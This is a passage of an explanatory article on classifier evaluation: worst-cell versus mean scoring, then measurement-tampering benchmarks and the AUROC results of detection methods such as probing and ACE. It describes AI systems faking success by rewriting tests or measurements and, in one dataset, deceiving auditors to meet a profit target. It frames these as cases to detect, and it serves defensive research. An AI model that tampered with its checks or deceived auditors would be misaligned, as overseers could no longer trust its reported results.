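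The last two also have the same mean, but one classifier relies on both features and the other uses neither. The second kind is common. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. Such a model is at chance on the training cells as well, so an evaluator who scores all four cells will notice it.

A worst-cell score is simply worst-group scoring applied to the held-out cells. The evaluator takes the log-odds towards the winning feature in the cell where they are lower:

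$$z_{\text{worst}}=\min(z_1,z_2)$$

If this is negative, the classifier followed one feature in one cell and the other feature in the other, so neither feature won outright.

The mean has an advantage of its own, though. Suppose a classifier leans towards language by $d$ nats and also has a general preference of $c$ nats for the answer X. Language indicates X for Spanish prose and Y for English code, so the two cells score

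$$z_1=d+c,\qquad z_2=d-c$$

Their mean is $d$, because the preference for X cancels out. The worst cell is $d-|c|$. For the uneven classifier, $d$ is 5.0 and $c$ is 4.8, so moving its decision threshold would fix it without any new training. The mean therefore better measures which feature influences a classifier more, while the worst cell is a better measure of how reliable the classifier is as it stands.

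The two scores would usually have agreed in the study. According to a note in its appendix, the gap between the held-out cells had a median of 1.3 nats and a mean of 1.8. A gap of 1.3 puts the worst cell 0.65 below the mean, which hardly matters when one feature wins by 10, but the gap does matter in close contests and in the minority of contests where it is much larger. The researchers tried to predict which cell would be weaker from the strengths of the two features and their overlap in the activations, but could not, so an evaluator has to measure both cells.

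The choice of training diagonal can also matter. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned the mood, but a model trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned the confidence. Averaging the two results would suggest that the features are about equally strong, although each clearly dominated in one case. Reversals like this were rare and happened almost only with fine-tuning.

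### Real and faked successes

In measurement tampering, the conflicting examples matter more than all the others. An AI system might be told to write a working program, with a set of tests as the only check. It could pass the tests by writing a good program or by interfering with them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which a classifier has to tell real successes from faked ones.

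In the simplest dataset, each example is a short piece of Python code. A list called a vault starts with a diamond in it, other code then acts on the vault, and three measurements check for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. In the trusted examples, which are the only ones with reliable labels, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted examples, the code may replace the diamond with a decoy or rewrite a measurement so that it always reports a diamond.

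A classifier that had learned only to predict whether all three measurements would be positive would do as follows on the untrusted training examples:

| Untrusted examples | Share | Its answer about the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, all measurements positive (real positive) | 40% | Right |
| Diamond gone, all measurements positive (fake positive) | 10% | Wrong |
| All measurements negative | 35% | Right |
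| Measurements disagree | 15% | Right |

The classifier is 90% accurate but misses every fake positive. The grid has only three occupied cells, because a diamond that is still in the vault almost always produces positive measurements. Fake positives are the only conflicting group, in which the measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is there.

Roger and colleagues therefore score classifiers only on the real and fake positives, using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, defines it as the probability that a random example of one class gets a higher score than a random example of the other. If $R$ is the set of $n_R$ real positives, $F$ the set of $n_F$ fake ones and $s_i$ the classifier's score for example $i$, it is

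$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_R n_F}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in F}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. Neither the decision threshold nor the ratio of real to fake examples affects the score.

Restricting the comparison to real and fake positives is essential. Suppose the classifier in the table gives every real and fake positive the same high score and every other example a low one. Its AUROC for "diamond present" would be about 0.92 over all the untrusted examples, because five sixths of the examples without a diamond have at least one negative measurement and so get the low score. Its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 on real against fake positives.

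A score somewhat above 0.5 is still weak evidence that a classifier has learned to detect the diamond. As Roger and colleagues point out, a model trained only to predict measurements may be more confident about real positives simply because nothing strange happens in them. Some simple methods scored below 0.5 on a second dataset of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditors, meaning they ranked fakes above real successes more often than not. A probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect on the same stories, so the information needed to tell the two apart was available.

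Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, their method for training heads that disagree on some of the unlabelled data, on both datasets. Because fakes are the only conflicting group, they trained for a single pattern of disagreement, in which the measurement head answers "yes" and the other answers "no". This also fixes in advance which head is the measurement head. They set the lower bound on the mix rate at 0.1, close to the true share of fakes.

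The best method on both datasets was an older one from the original benchmark, called probing for evidence of tampering. It works in three steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements.
2. Train a probe on its activations to separate untrusted examples whose measurements disagree from trusted examples.
3. Apply the probe to examples whose measurements are all positive, and treat those that resemble the first kind as fakes.

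The probe is based on the assumption that disagreement between measurements often signals a failed attempt to tamper, and that successful attempts may look similar inside the model. Averaged over eight runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE scored below the probe but well above two simple baselines, and DivDis scored between ACE and the baselines. Neither ACE nor DivDis used the measurements on the untrusted examples. Daniels and colleagues suggest that such methods could be useful against a system skilled enough that its tampering never fails, in which case the probe would have nothing to learn from.

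The original benchmark reported lower scores for the same probing method, 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect the gap comes from differences in the starting model's random initialization and the order of its training data, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

These differences are larger than they look. The last column below gives the share of real positives that a filter would reject if its threshold let through 5% of the fake ones, assuming that both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

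| Dataset | Results from | AUROC | Real successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Daniels and colleagues | 0.985 | 8% |
| Diamonds | Roger and colleagues | 0.95 | 25% |
| Stories | Daniels and colleagues | 0.961 | 20% |
| Stories | Roger and colleagues | 0.86 | 55% |

A user of such a filter also has to set the threshold without knowing which examples are fakes. On the diamonds, Roger and colleagues fitted two normal curves to the unlabelled scores of all the positive examples and assumed that the curve with the lower mean represented the fakes. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and let through 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with another. They expect setting the threshold to be harder on real data, where the scores may form more than two clusters.

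AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the fakes are. At an AUROC of 0.985, under the same assumption about the scores, the filter rejects 95% of the fakes and 8% of the real successes. If a fifth of all positive examples are fakes, as in the diamond training data, about 75% of the rejected examples are fakes. If only 1% are, the figure drops to 11%, and a person checking the rejected examples would spend most of the time on real successes. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* therefore recommends average precision for rare classes. This metric summarizes the share of flagged examples that are correct across all thresholds.
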